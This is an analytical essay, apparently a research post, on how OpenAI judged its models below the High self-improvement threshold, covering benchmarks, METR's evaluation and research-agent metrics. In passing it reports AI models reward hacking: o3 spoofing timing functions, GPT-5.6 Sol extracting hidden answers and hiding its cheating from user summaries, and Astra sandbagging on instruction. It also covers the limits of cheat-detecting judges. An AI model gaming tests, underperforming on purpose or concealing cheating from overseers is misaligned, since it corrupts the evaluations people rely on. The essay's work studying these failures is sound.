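The human score is also a poor guide to what one engineer could do in the same time. OpenAI links it to a November 2024 speedrun log, and that record came from a public competition in which people build on each other's work. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that OpenAI gave its models less than a day. In the study's own tests, 18 models made 153 attempts at a related speedrun, each lasting up to eight days on eight H200 chips. On a single chip, if each training run takes an hour, a model can complete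 at most 24 runs in a day, and it needs some of them to find out which ideas don't work.

OpenAI calls the human solution the "current" best, but the public record has continued to improve. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes several of the changes behind one period of progress. One change addresses a common inefficiency in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Parts of the network often do little except look at the previous word, and the usual mechanism for comparing words is a wasteful way to do that, so the programmers added a small component to do it instead. A further 20% cut would bring the 16.6-minute solution down to 13.3 minutes and give it a score of about 78%.

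The models' low scores are more surprising because many of the best human methods are public. A model that remembered the 2024 solution and could adapt it to OpenAI's set-up should have cut the time by far more than 10%. Perhaps the models couldn't get the methods to work in time, or perhaps OpenAI's rules didn't let them copy a published solution. If copying was banned, the low scores would be much weaker evidence of low ability, but OpenAI does not say whether it was.

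### PostTrainBench Lite: improving an existing model

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then use post-training to make it follow instructions and solve problems. PostTrainBench Lite tests whether a model can do the post-training. The model under test gets a small base model, one H100 GPU, internet access and public datasets. It has five hours to choose the training data and method, run the training, and use the results to decide what to try next.

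OpenAI pairs three base models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM3-3B) with four benchmarks, making 12 combinations. The benchmarks are AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), HumanEval (short programming exercises) and BFCL (calling software functions correctly). The full PostTrainBench has more combinations and allows ten hours for each.

The score compares the gain with that of a reference, a version of the same base model that has already been trained to follow instructions:

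score = (*S*_trial − *S*_base) / (*S*_instruct − *S*_base),

again limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the base model gets 20% on a benchmark, the reference gets 60%, and the model under test raises the base model to 50%, it earns

(50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.75.

Reaching 90% would earn a score of 1, the same as reaching 60%, so the test can't show how far a model surpasses the reference. A perfect score also wouldn't show that the model under test could replace the reference's developers, because they had to produce a model that was useful for many purposes, while the model under test can focus on one benchmark and let everything else get worse.

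Small benchmarks can also make the score change in large steps. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions. If a base model solves three and the reference solves nine, each extra correct answer is worth a sixth of the full reward.

Sol's 50.3% and Terra's 51.5% are effectively equal, since a reward 0.14 higher on one combination would account for the difference. Both beat GPT-5.5 by a wider margin, and OpenAI credited them with choosing training data better and using the time better. But they often fell back on the same few strategies and did not reliably carry out a complete training plan across different models and benchmarks. In *ImportAI 449*, an issue of his AI research newsletter, Clark used PostTrainBench to assess whether language models can refine other models on their own, and answered "Somewhat". That also seems to fit Sol's result, though Sol has since post-trained a real OpenAI model.

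Higher reasoning effort did not always help. It sometimes led models to focus too narrowly on the evaluation, which OpenAI called a poor research decision that also hurt their scores. In *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, which covers later versions of Sol and Luna that also remained below High, OpenAI says it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. But on PostTrainBench Lite, a lower setting may produce the best result.

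### MLE-Bench Revised

MLE-Bench Revised contains 72 machine-learning competition problems, some from the original 2024 test and others from 2025 and 2026. One of the newer problems comes from the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, run by the Arc Institute, a research organisation. The model can submit up to three solutions and see how each performs on the test data.

OpenAI sets the scale using a range of strong solutions generated by a system that uses extra computing power. A model's score is its percentile rank among these solutions, so a score of 60% would mean that it beat about 60% of them, not 60% of human competitors. OpenAI says the revised test is closer to saturation than the original but gives a clearer signal.

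### Shortcuts

An automatic score can improve without the kernel or model getting better. On KernelGen 1P, OpenAI rules out running the calculation on the CPU instead of the AI chip. It also rules out spoofing the benchmark, which METR caught o3 doing by replacing the timing functions, and tailoring the code so closely to the grading software that it would work less well elsewhere.

NanoGPT has a similar weakness. A model could train the small language model on the text it will be tested on and reach the target quickly without the small model learning to predict new text. OpenAI prohibits using hidden evaluation data but doesn't explain how it detects violations.

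Cheating is easier on PostTrainBench Lite because the model has internet access and the benchmarks are public. Another language model judges whether the model cheated, for example by training on the test questions, and scores the attempt 0 if it did. Some cases are probably hard to judge. A model is allowed to collect arithmetic problems that resemble those in GSM8K, but it might reproduce actual GSM8K questions from memory while generating practice material.

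Mistakes by this judge could noticeably change the result. With one attempt at each of the 12 combinations, if the judge missed a single cheat and the attempt earned full marks instead of 0, the average would rise by 8.3 points, which is most of the 11.5-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Sol. OpenAI gives no error rate for the judge and does not say whether the judge has access to the model's reasoning or only to its code and final report.

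That could matter a great deal, judging by OpenAI's account of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute gave Sol machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. In its private reasoning, Sol often described its strategies as cheating, but it played them down or left them out of its summary for the user, so a judge that relied on the summary would have missed them.

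If OpenAI catches every cheat, a model that could have improved the base model honestly but cheated instead gets 0, the same score as a model that had no idea what to do. OpenAI would be right not to reward the cheating, but the 0 would understate the model's research ability.

### From one GPU to a frontier training run

OpenAI warns that success on NanoGPT does not show that a model can "design, derisk, and operate frontier scale pretraining runs". Derisking a run means finding out beforehand what might go wrong, usually through smaller experiments. A failed NanoGPT experiment uses only a little time on one chip, but a setting that speeds up a small model might make a large one unstable after weeks of training on thousands of chips. Someone then has to decide whether to restart, go back to an earlier checkpoint or carry on, and a wrong choice could waste millions of dollars.

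Prime Intellect similarly lacks "strong conviction" that methods developed in a speedrun like its own would scale or that developers would use them in real training. So a model could become very good at the speedrun by finding tricks that work only for one small program.

This caveat matters more for the Critical threshold, which requires fully automated AI research, than for High. A mid-career research engineer is unlikely to plan and run a frontier training run alone, but can still be very useful by making kernels faster or running small experiments. A model could therefore reach High without being able to do frontier-scale work, so failing to demonstrate that ability doesn't rule out High.

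## How OpenAI reasoned from test scores to "below High"

From o1-preview in September 2024 to GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, OpenAI placed its models below High in self-improvement, or in the broader Model Autonomy category that came before it. Over those two years, its models went from failing to make most ordinary code changes to solving about four in five research bugs. OpenAI changed its evidence for the "below High" rating several times during that period.

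### The verdicts and their grounds

The table gives the reason OpenAI stated for each verdict or, failing that, the most relevant result.

| Model | Date of card | Verdict | Stated ground or main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, o1-mini and o1 | September and December 2024 | Low in Model Autonomy | Good interview answers, but unreliable work on longer computer jobs |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Medium in Model Autonomy | Poor results on real-world research tasks, including 0% on OpenAI PRs |
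| Deep research | February 2025 | Medium in Model Autonomy | 68% on SWE-bench Verified, enough for Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Low in Model Autonomy | 38% on SWE-bench Verified |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Below High | Poor performance on more realistic, open-ended tasks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Below High | Highest score on OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA) was 2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | Below High | No "plausible chance" of High; test results "indicate we can rule this out" |
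| GPT-5.5 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 | Below High (inferred) | Lower scores than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was itself below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | Below High | Models solve "only a subset" of difficult debugging tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, updated | August 2026 | Below High | No new self-improvement tests; Sol similar to the July version |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Below High | 78.05% on debugging, below the indicative threshold |
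| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | September 2026 | Below High | Slightly lower debugging scores than their predecessors |

The verdict on GPT-5.5 is a safe inference, because OpenAI called Sol "a step function better" than GPT-5.5, and Sol beat it on all four self-improvement tests with published figures.

OpenAI's wording became weaker in 2026. In March, OpenAI wrote that it could rule out High for GPT-5.4. In July, it wrote only that none of the GPT-5.6 models "reach our High threshold", and it used almost the same words for Astra in September. A model can fail to reach a threshold in testing and still have the capability. OpenAI may not have intended the change, but the later wording fits the evidence better.

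### The argument behind the verdict

OpenAI does not lay out its reasoning as a formal argument. The GPT-5.4 verdict seems to depend on three premises:

1. A model with High capability would score well on these tests.
2. OpenAI tested the model at full strength.
3. The model scored lower than a High model would.

If all three premises are true, the model is not High. In practice, each premise is more or less probable, and if one is weak, a low score can be very weak evidence that the model is below High.

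Suppose that before testing, a model has a 10% chance of being High, and that 95% of models that are not High would score below the threshold. If a High model would score below it only 5% of the time, a low score reduces the probability that this model is High to

0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6%. But if a High model would score below the threshold 60% of the time, perhaps because the test is extremely hard or the testers used poor tools, the probability falls only to 6.6%. The same score could therefore nearly settle the question or hardly affect it.

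### Would a High model do well on these tests?

The o3 results probably do support a rating below High. The model failed more than half of the internal pull requests, most of which were presumably routine for the employees who had made them. Strict grading may have lowered its score, but a highly performant engineer with clear instructions should do better.

The case that GPT-5.4 was below High was less straightforward. OpenAI cited three tests. GPT-5.4 did slightly better than earlier models on Monorepo-Bench, which OpenAI described four months later as close to saturation. It did significantly better than the comparison models on a version of the original MLE-Bench with 30 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, where success meant earning at least a bronze medal. OpenAI's conclusion therefore seems to have depended mainly on the third test, OPQA, where no model scored above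 8.33%.

But every OPQA problem had taken an OpenAI team more than a day. A mid-career engineer working alone, with only the saved files, might fail most of them as well. A model could meet the definition of High by being a very good assistant, even if it couldn't quickly solve problems that had delayed a whole team. A low score on a test this hard therefore may not rule out High.

The newer debugging test is more suitable because some of its bugs took people only hours. But those people were experienced OpenAI researchers who presumably knew the experiments well. OpenAI has not published how many of the 41 bugs a mid-career engineer could solve without that background.

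The tests are also narrower than the definition of High. They measure whether a model can complete one task at a time, whereas the Preparedness Framework defines High by a model's effect on OpenAI's whole research staff compared with 2024. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI shortened that definition to "equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer", which is still broader than what the tests measure.

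A model might match the effect of a human assistant without having all of an assistant's skills. Suppose an assistant would save a researcher 15 hours a week. A model that saves one hour on each of 15 small jobs has the same effect, even if it can never solve a problem that would take an engineer a full day. It could reach High under the framework while scoring close to zero on OPQA. OpenAI can also run thousands of copies of a model at once, which might make up for some of the skills it lacks.

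Conversely, a model might solve most of the debugging tasks but save little time, because researchers rarely encounter such bugs or because they have to check every fix themselves. The shortened definition makes it easier to defend ruling out High, since a model that lacks an important engineering skill is clearly not equivalent to an engineer. But such a model might still have as much effect on research as an engineer.

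### Did OpenAI test the models at full strength?

In both the GPT-5.4 and Astra cards, OpenAI wrote that it had tried several elicitation methods but that its results were still a lower bound. Additional training, longer attempts or different software might reveal more ability. This caveat is sensible, but OpenAI needs an upper bound to conclude that a model is below High, and a lower bound can only show that a model has a capability.

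In its August update for GPT-5.6, OpenAI described its results at maximum reasoning effort as an upper bound, but wrote later in the same card that evaluations "represent a lower bound". The two statements are consistent if maximum effort gives the best result among the settings OpenAI tried, but some untried method might do better.

A score that is only a lower bound on a model's ability can still help rule out High capability if the model is far enough below the threshold. Better tools once raised o3-mini's score on SWE-bench Verified by about 22 points. A gain of that size would have raised the best OPQA score from about 8% to 30%, which is still low, but it would raise Astra's debugging score to 100%. OpenAI's testing software has presumably improved since o3-mini, so a gain that large is unlikely now, but a much smaller one might be enough to put Astra over the threshold.

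OpenAI tested Astra more intensively in cybersecurity. In an expert-led assessment, Astra could use up to 64 subagents (copies that work on parts of a problem) to attack a real browser. After 29 hours, it found an attack that worked on a version without some of the browser's usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Models had only five hours on PostTrainBench Lite. A short limit makes the test cheaper, but a failure within five hours is weaker evidence that a model could not do the work in a week.

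A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this and hide it, then concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model doing so.

### How far below the threshold were the scores?

The text of the Astra card mentions a High threshold only for the debugging test, without giving its value. In an appendix added on 22 September, OpenAI wrote instead that Astra "remains below the Critical threshold" on that test. This is probably a mistake, since the main text refers to High and the rest of the appendix repeats the same results. But if the appendix were right, readers would not know whether Astra had passed the High threshold on debugging.

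OpenAI also does not explain how it combines the five results. Astra could have passed two tests and still been below High if a model had to exceed the thresholds on most of them, but it must have failed all five if one pass were enough. OpenAI can give some tests more weight than others when it judges the results as a whole, but readers cannot check the rating without knowing roughly what those weights are.

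For its tests of Critical biology capability, OpenAI did disclose a rule, which it called the "currently applicable majority rule". In August, it skipped one of the three tests because the updated Sol had already scored below the threshold on the other two, so the third result could not have changed the outcome.

In the same card, OpenAI gave a different reason for skipping all the self-improvement tests. The updated Sol had shown similar capabilities to the July version on "several intelligence evaluations", and the July version was below High. This is reasonable if the July version was far below High. If it was only just below, a small improvement could have been enough to reach High, and might not have shown up in a general measure of intelligence. OpenAI did repeat many of its biology and cybersecurity tests for the update.

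OpenAI later made the role of each test somewhat clearer. The self-improvement section of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, separates evaluations used to assess whether a model reaches High from "additional informational assessments". OpenAI had made a similar distinction for cybersecurity in July.

### Biology: published thresholds and expert scores

OpenAI is much more open about how it decides whether a model is High in biology. It uses four tests of whether a model could help a novice with laboratory work, and it bases each threshold on how experts performed. OpenAI published these results for Astra:

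| Test | Basis for the threshold | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal virology troubleshooting | About the 80th percentile of 36 virology experts | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 80th percentile of 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Experts' most common answer to each question | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
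| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile of 12 experts with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, so OpenAI took the precaution of treating it as High, but noted that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. Astra passed the tacit knowledge test only because OpenAI counted refusals as successes. A model that refuses a dangerous question may know the answer, so this method gives a cautious upper estimate of what the model knows.

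OpenAI makes the opposite choice on PostTrainBench Lite, where an attempt that involves cheating scores 0. To rule out High capability, OpenAI would also need to estimate how well the model could have done without cheating.

The biology thresholds are also surprisingly low compared with the debugging threshold, which is above 78.05%. If OpenAI engineers found unfamiliar research bugs as difficult as the biologists found the TroubleshootingBench problems, Astra would already score far higher than most of them. The comparison may be unfair, because an engineer can run code and try several explanations over a day or more. But OpenAI has published no human scores to show whether its debugging threshold is too high.

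OpenAI has not published a High threshold based on the scores of mid-career engineers for any of the self-improvement tests in the 2026 cards. The closest comparisons with people are the bronze medals on the original MLE-Bench and the human record on NanoGPT, both from open competitions. For OPQA and the debugging test, OpenAI describes only how long its own staff took.

### Cybersecurity: High unless OpenAI can rule it out

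In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI ruled out High capability in self-improvement but treated the model as High in cybersecurity, although OpenAI "cannot be certain that it actually has these capabilities". OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced weaknesses, automating a whole attack, and operating consistently. It chose one test for each skill and set what it called canary thresholds.

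OpenAI considered excellent results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High. GPT-5.4 met every canary threshold, so OpenAI could not rule out High and treated the model as if it had the capability. GPT-5.4 passed 11 of 15 scenarios, or 73%, on one of the tests, a simulated network called Cyber Range. That met the canary threshold, whereas Astra's 78% on debugging was not enough for High in self-improvement. The percentages are not directly comparable, because one success in 16 attempts counted as a pass on Cyber Range. Still, they show that OpenAI does not require near-perfect performance before it takes precautions.

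OpenAI could have used the same logic for self-improvement. It would have needed to list the skills that any High model must have, choose a test for each, and treat a model as High once it passed them all. The cards describe individual skills, such as debugging and kernel optimisation, but include no argument that every High model must have each of them. A model could be an excellent research assistant without being able to write fast code for OpenAI's own chips.

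OpenAI's definition of the Critical level in cybersecurity includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected software, and its tests closely matched that definition. In July, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol several days and a large amount of computing power to find and exploit such flaws in real software, including browsers. Sol found promising flaws but could not turn them into a complete attack, which OpenAI treated as evidence that the model was below Critical. Because Sol had attempted the dangerous task itself, there was much less doubt about whether the test was relevant.

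A new model, Astra, overtook the reassuring July result in less than two months. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that by August, Astra had done well enough in early tests that OpenAI "cannot rule out" the Critical level. After further testing, OpenAI rated the model Critical.

Self-improvement scores increased quickly over the same period. The best debugging score rose from 68.3% for Sol to 78.05% for Astra, and another gain of the same size would put the next model at about 88%. Two scores are too few for a reliable forecast, but they show why a conclusion about one model is weak evidence about its successor.

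The published evidence does not seem strong enough to rule out High for Astra, as OpenAI's cybersecurity standard would require if applied here. Astra may have been close to the debugging threshold, and it is not clear that every High model would exceed that threshold. OpenAI may have better evidence internally, but it did not repeat the "rule this out" claim it had made for GPT-5.4.

Treating the categories differently is defensible. If OpenAI waits too long to call a model High in biology, a customer might use it to cause serious harm soon after release. High self-improvement mainly affects how quickly OpenAI can develop later models, so the company has more time to correct a mistake. Applying the High label too early could also make it less useful as a warning that research is accelerating. But a High rating would have added few duties for Astra, and a late one leaves less time to prepare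 for Critical.

### What happens when OpenAI replaces a test

Later models saturating a test does not invalidate an earlier finding that a model was below High. If o3 could not complete most of OpenAI's internal changes in April 2025, that is still true now that other models have succeeded.

Faulty questions are a more serious problem. The impossible problems in OPQA weaken the case OpenAI made in March that GPT-5.4 was below High, because even a High model would have failed them. GPT-5.4 almost certainly failed most of the solvable problems too, but the statement that it had no "plausible chance" of reaching High now seems too confident given the published evidence.

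By the time OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6, it had replaced or revised all three tests cited for GPT-5.4. Those changes alone would not mean that GPT-5.4 was High. Passing each test was at most necessary for a High rating, and a model that passes one may fail another.

In July, OpenAI reported that Sol had done meaningfully better than GPT-5.4 on the new debugging test, and Sol was still below High. If OpenAI has used the same debugging threshold since July, GPT-5.4 was below that threshold too. This gives the March verdict some new support, so it was probably right even though part of the original evidence was poor.

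The change is more of a problem for readers trying to follow progress. The scores of GPT-5.5, Sol and Astra on the debugging test form a short trend, but readers can't connect it to the OPQA scores from 2025, because OpenAI replaced the tests and the text of the GPT-5.6 card doesn't give Sol's scores on the old ones.

OpenAI handled a similar change in biology more helpfully. In the Astra card, it reported results from two retiring tests one last time alongside their replacements and explained what was wrong with the old tests. In one, a model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many would. Some development versions inferred that only one would from the phrase "single_true" in a test environment setting. OpenAI found the flaw by reading the models' transcripts. A similar account of the impossible OPQA problems would have shown how informative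 the earlier scores still were.

### Outside criticism and OpenAI's position

The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called that model's system card thin and much less informative than those from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. If the model had new dangerous capabilities, thezvi writes, "I am very not confident that the tests here would pick it up." The writer suggests that all major developers run every test that any one of them uses, which would make models easier to compare.

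The same review still concludes that GPT-5.5 is unlikely to pose major new risks, based on an overall impression that includes how people were reacting to the model. It finds GPT-5.5 "far enough from the edge to be conclusive". Relying on an overall impression is sensible for a model with a large safety margin, but it becomes less reliable as models approach a threshold, which is when OpenAI most needs good tests.

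OpenAI can reply that its Safety Advisory Group sees more than the public card contains and its staff use the models in their own research every day. OpenAI may therefore have good reasons for a verdict that the published scores do not fully support. It also needs to protect its code, and publishing the debugging tasks could make them useless for testing later models.

These points justify keeping the tasks secret, but publishing the threshold, which is only a number, would reveal no code and would not help a model fix a bug. OpenAI's own staff already know the threshold, so OpenAI could face pressure to keep a model just below it whether or not it is public. Uncertainty about the right value is not a strong reason for secrecy. For three new tests of Critical biology capability, OpenAI wrote that setting a threshold was "difficult" but published preliminary ones after internal discussions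 and a survey of 14 outside experts.

OpenAI has since given outsiders more access. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) are assessing the company's models in a secure, on-site environment. Their work covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring, with agreed rules for publishing findings and resolving disputes. This work could help uncover deliberate underperformance, but it does not appear to include checking whether models reach the High threshold for self-improvement. The changes to the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI promised in August also focused on other matters, mainly monitoring and dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

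The time required may be the best explanation for the lack of human scores. A biologist can answer a troubleshooting question fairly quickly, but each debugging task took experienced researchers hours or days. If an engineer needed one day per bug, having 12 engineers attempt all 41 would take 492 working days. OpenAI could instead give each bug to one engineer who had not seen it before. That would take about 41 working days in total and still show whether a score of 78% is below what a good mid-career engineer can do.

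## Evidence from real research work and outside testers

OpenAI can also judge its models by how much they help its own researchers. In September 2026, the company rated GPT-6 Astra below High and announced that it had an "automated research intern". Outside researchers have tested agents on long software tasks and research questions with no known answer.

### The automated research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, defines a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building such a system. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

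Most of the published measurements are of how much researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless fix adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours solving the problem. OpenAI also reports a record number of experiments per researcher, but its computing power had grown too, so agents may not account for the whole increase.

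The evidence that the agents are useful for technical support is better. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal help channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. Researchers apparently found the agents' answers good enough to ask colleagues less often.

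OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, a person had to intervene at least once. That figure doesn't show whether the person answered a brief question or rescued a failing project.

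The analysis leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If agents clearly succeeded at 40 out of 100 tasks, clearly failed at 40 and had unclear results on 20, the reported success rate would be 50%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they probably favour those they expect an agent to manage.

The longest tasks for which OpenAI gives a figure in the text would take a person four to eight hours. The definition of an intern includes tasks that take a few days, so these figures do not directly support the most ambitious part of the claim.

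### Newer measurements from October

In November, OpenAI published an update with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). It estimates how often agents finish a task without human help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

The results behind these averages vary widely by kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Its rows include both broad categories and specific tasks.

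| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

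The lowest rates matter most for the High threshold, because building environments and writing inference code are typical jobs for a research engineer. The agents did better at watching and explaining than at building. No human rates are available for comparison. Engineers ask questions when a request is vague, so even a good one might finish well under 100% of such tasks without help.

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed the mix of tasks they delegate as the models improved. The rates understate the agents' improvement if researchers began handing over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

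### Sol's training of Luna

OpenAI's best-known example of a longer job dates from July. A researcher used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to give GPT-5.6 Sol what the company called a "fairly under-specified prompt" for post-training the smaller Luna model. Sol had to find the right training configurations, pick suitable GPUs, launch the training script and check that everything was running correctly. OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

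A few days later, OpenAI employee Jason Liu described a more modest achievement. According to an update to The Decoder's article, most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, and Sol adapted it for the smaller model. Liu estimated that two staff researchers would otherwise have needed perhaps two extra weeks, or about 20 working days between them.

That is still much longer than any task in OpenAI's published success rates, and it produced a model that OpenAI released. An assistant that can take on two weeks of such work from a short instruction sounds a lot like the one in the definition of High. Sol had an existing recipe to follow, which also explains how it could do this work but earn only about half marks on PostTrainBench Lite, where it had to devise the training plan itself.

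But this is one success, which OpenAI chose to publicise. It is unclear how many similar jobs failed, or whether Luna would have been better if people had adapted the recipe. Agents later succeeded without help in only 35% of attempts to launch training runs, so the Luna job may not have been typical. OpenAI advertised the job at the launch as its most striking example of automated research. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 81-page GPT-5.6 system card, where OpenAI rated Sol below High, does not mention it.

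### Fifteen minutes at 80% reliability

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam draws a much less impressive conclusion from OpenAI's data. He looks at how long a task can be before agents' success rate falls below 80%, rather than how often they finish a task of a certain length. From the September chart, he estimates this limit at about 15 minutes and finds that it hardly changed between January and July.

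After the November update, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gave a figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine for Google. Naam had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools.

An agent that fails one 16-minute task in five can still finish almost half of the tasks that take three hours. In OpenAI's October data, success falls by 11 points, from 46% to 35%, when tasks become about twice as long. Getting from three hours down to 16 minutes means halving the length about 3.5 times. If each halving added 11 points, the success rate at 16 minutes would be

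46 + 3.5 × 11 ≈ 85%,

which is close to Naam's 80%.

The chosen reliability level therefore affects how fast progress seems. At 80% reliability, Naam found slow growth from June to October, while unaided success on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled between March and October. High reliability matters most when mistakes are hard to spot. If a researcher can tell within a minute that an agent has failed, a 46% chance of saving three hours is well worth having.

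Naam compares these lengths with an extrapolation from benchmark results, which gives an 80% task length of nearly nine hours, 33 times his figure for OpenAI. Part of the difference arises because benchmark times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows the system might be up to ten times as fast. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark estimate would be more than three times his figure. This is a good reason not to infer a model's usefulness inside OpenAI from its benchmark scores.

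Naam mainly argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI but estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. That argument applies to the Critical threshold rather than to High, which requires only a good assistant.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

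In June 2026, METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its own software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. Sol cheated so often that METR could not settle on a figure. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

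| How METR counted cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

If a model attempts ten long tasks and solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six, its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator ignores those attempts. When METR left out the cheating, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

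METR considers none of the three estimates robust. The lowest is probably the best guide to how useful Sol would be as an assistant, since a researcher gains nothing from a program that only appears to work. But, as on PostTrainBench Lite, counting cheating as failure may understate what Sol could do honestly.

METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and was below the Critical threshold. It based this mainly on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Together these suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

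This does not show whether Sol had reached High, because a model can be a good engineering assistant without being able to run a research programme alone. METR's reasoning would not settle the question either if other leading models had already reached High.

The evaluation was not fully independent. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it did not change any conclusions because of that review, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

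### Research questions without a known answer

In all these tests, someone had already defined what a solution would look like. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do research without such a definition. They gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public and asked the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation.

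The researchers tried it with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a table of data differs too much from the data a model was trained on. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for running the AI model, additional GPU time and internet access. It used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

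The authors rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. But the agents handled nearly all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and solving every technical obstacle except one fault in the agent software. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions on this point had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

The agents failed mainly because of poor judgement. In the data study, the agent tested a few signals inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". In the personas study, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget.

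AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious flaws in the drafts. The agents still had most of their budget left and should have rethought the experiments, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. Human researchers do this too, but usually when they have less of their budget left.

The study is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Four of the original authors were co-authors of the study, and they may have preferred their own approaches to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews so other experts could check them. They also repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to see whether the choice of model explained the failures, and got a similar result.

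A conference paper also demands more than High, which requires an engineering assistant, not an independent researcher. The engineering in the experiment is modest evidence that agents could fill that assistant role. The supervision included in High's definition would probably have helped, since a researcher who checked in after five hours could have told the agent to test more methods before choosing one.

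The good engineering seems to conflict with OpenAI's 25% success rate on inference code. A likely explanation is that the agents in the shadow evaluations built small projects from scratch, while OpenAI's agents had to change large systems that other people depend on. OpenAI's researchers work with such systems, so the company's own figures are the better guide to whether a model is High.

### Can OpenAI have a research intern but no High model?

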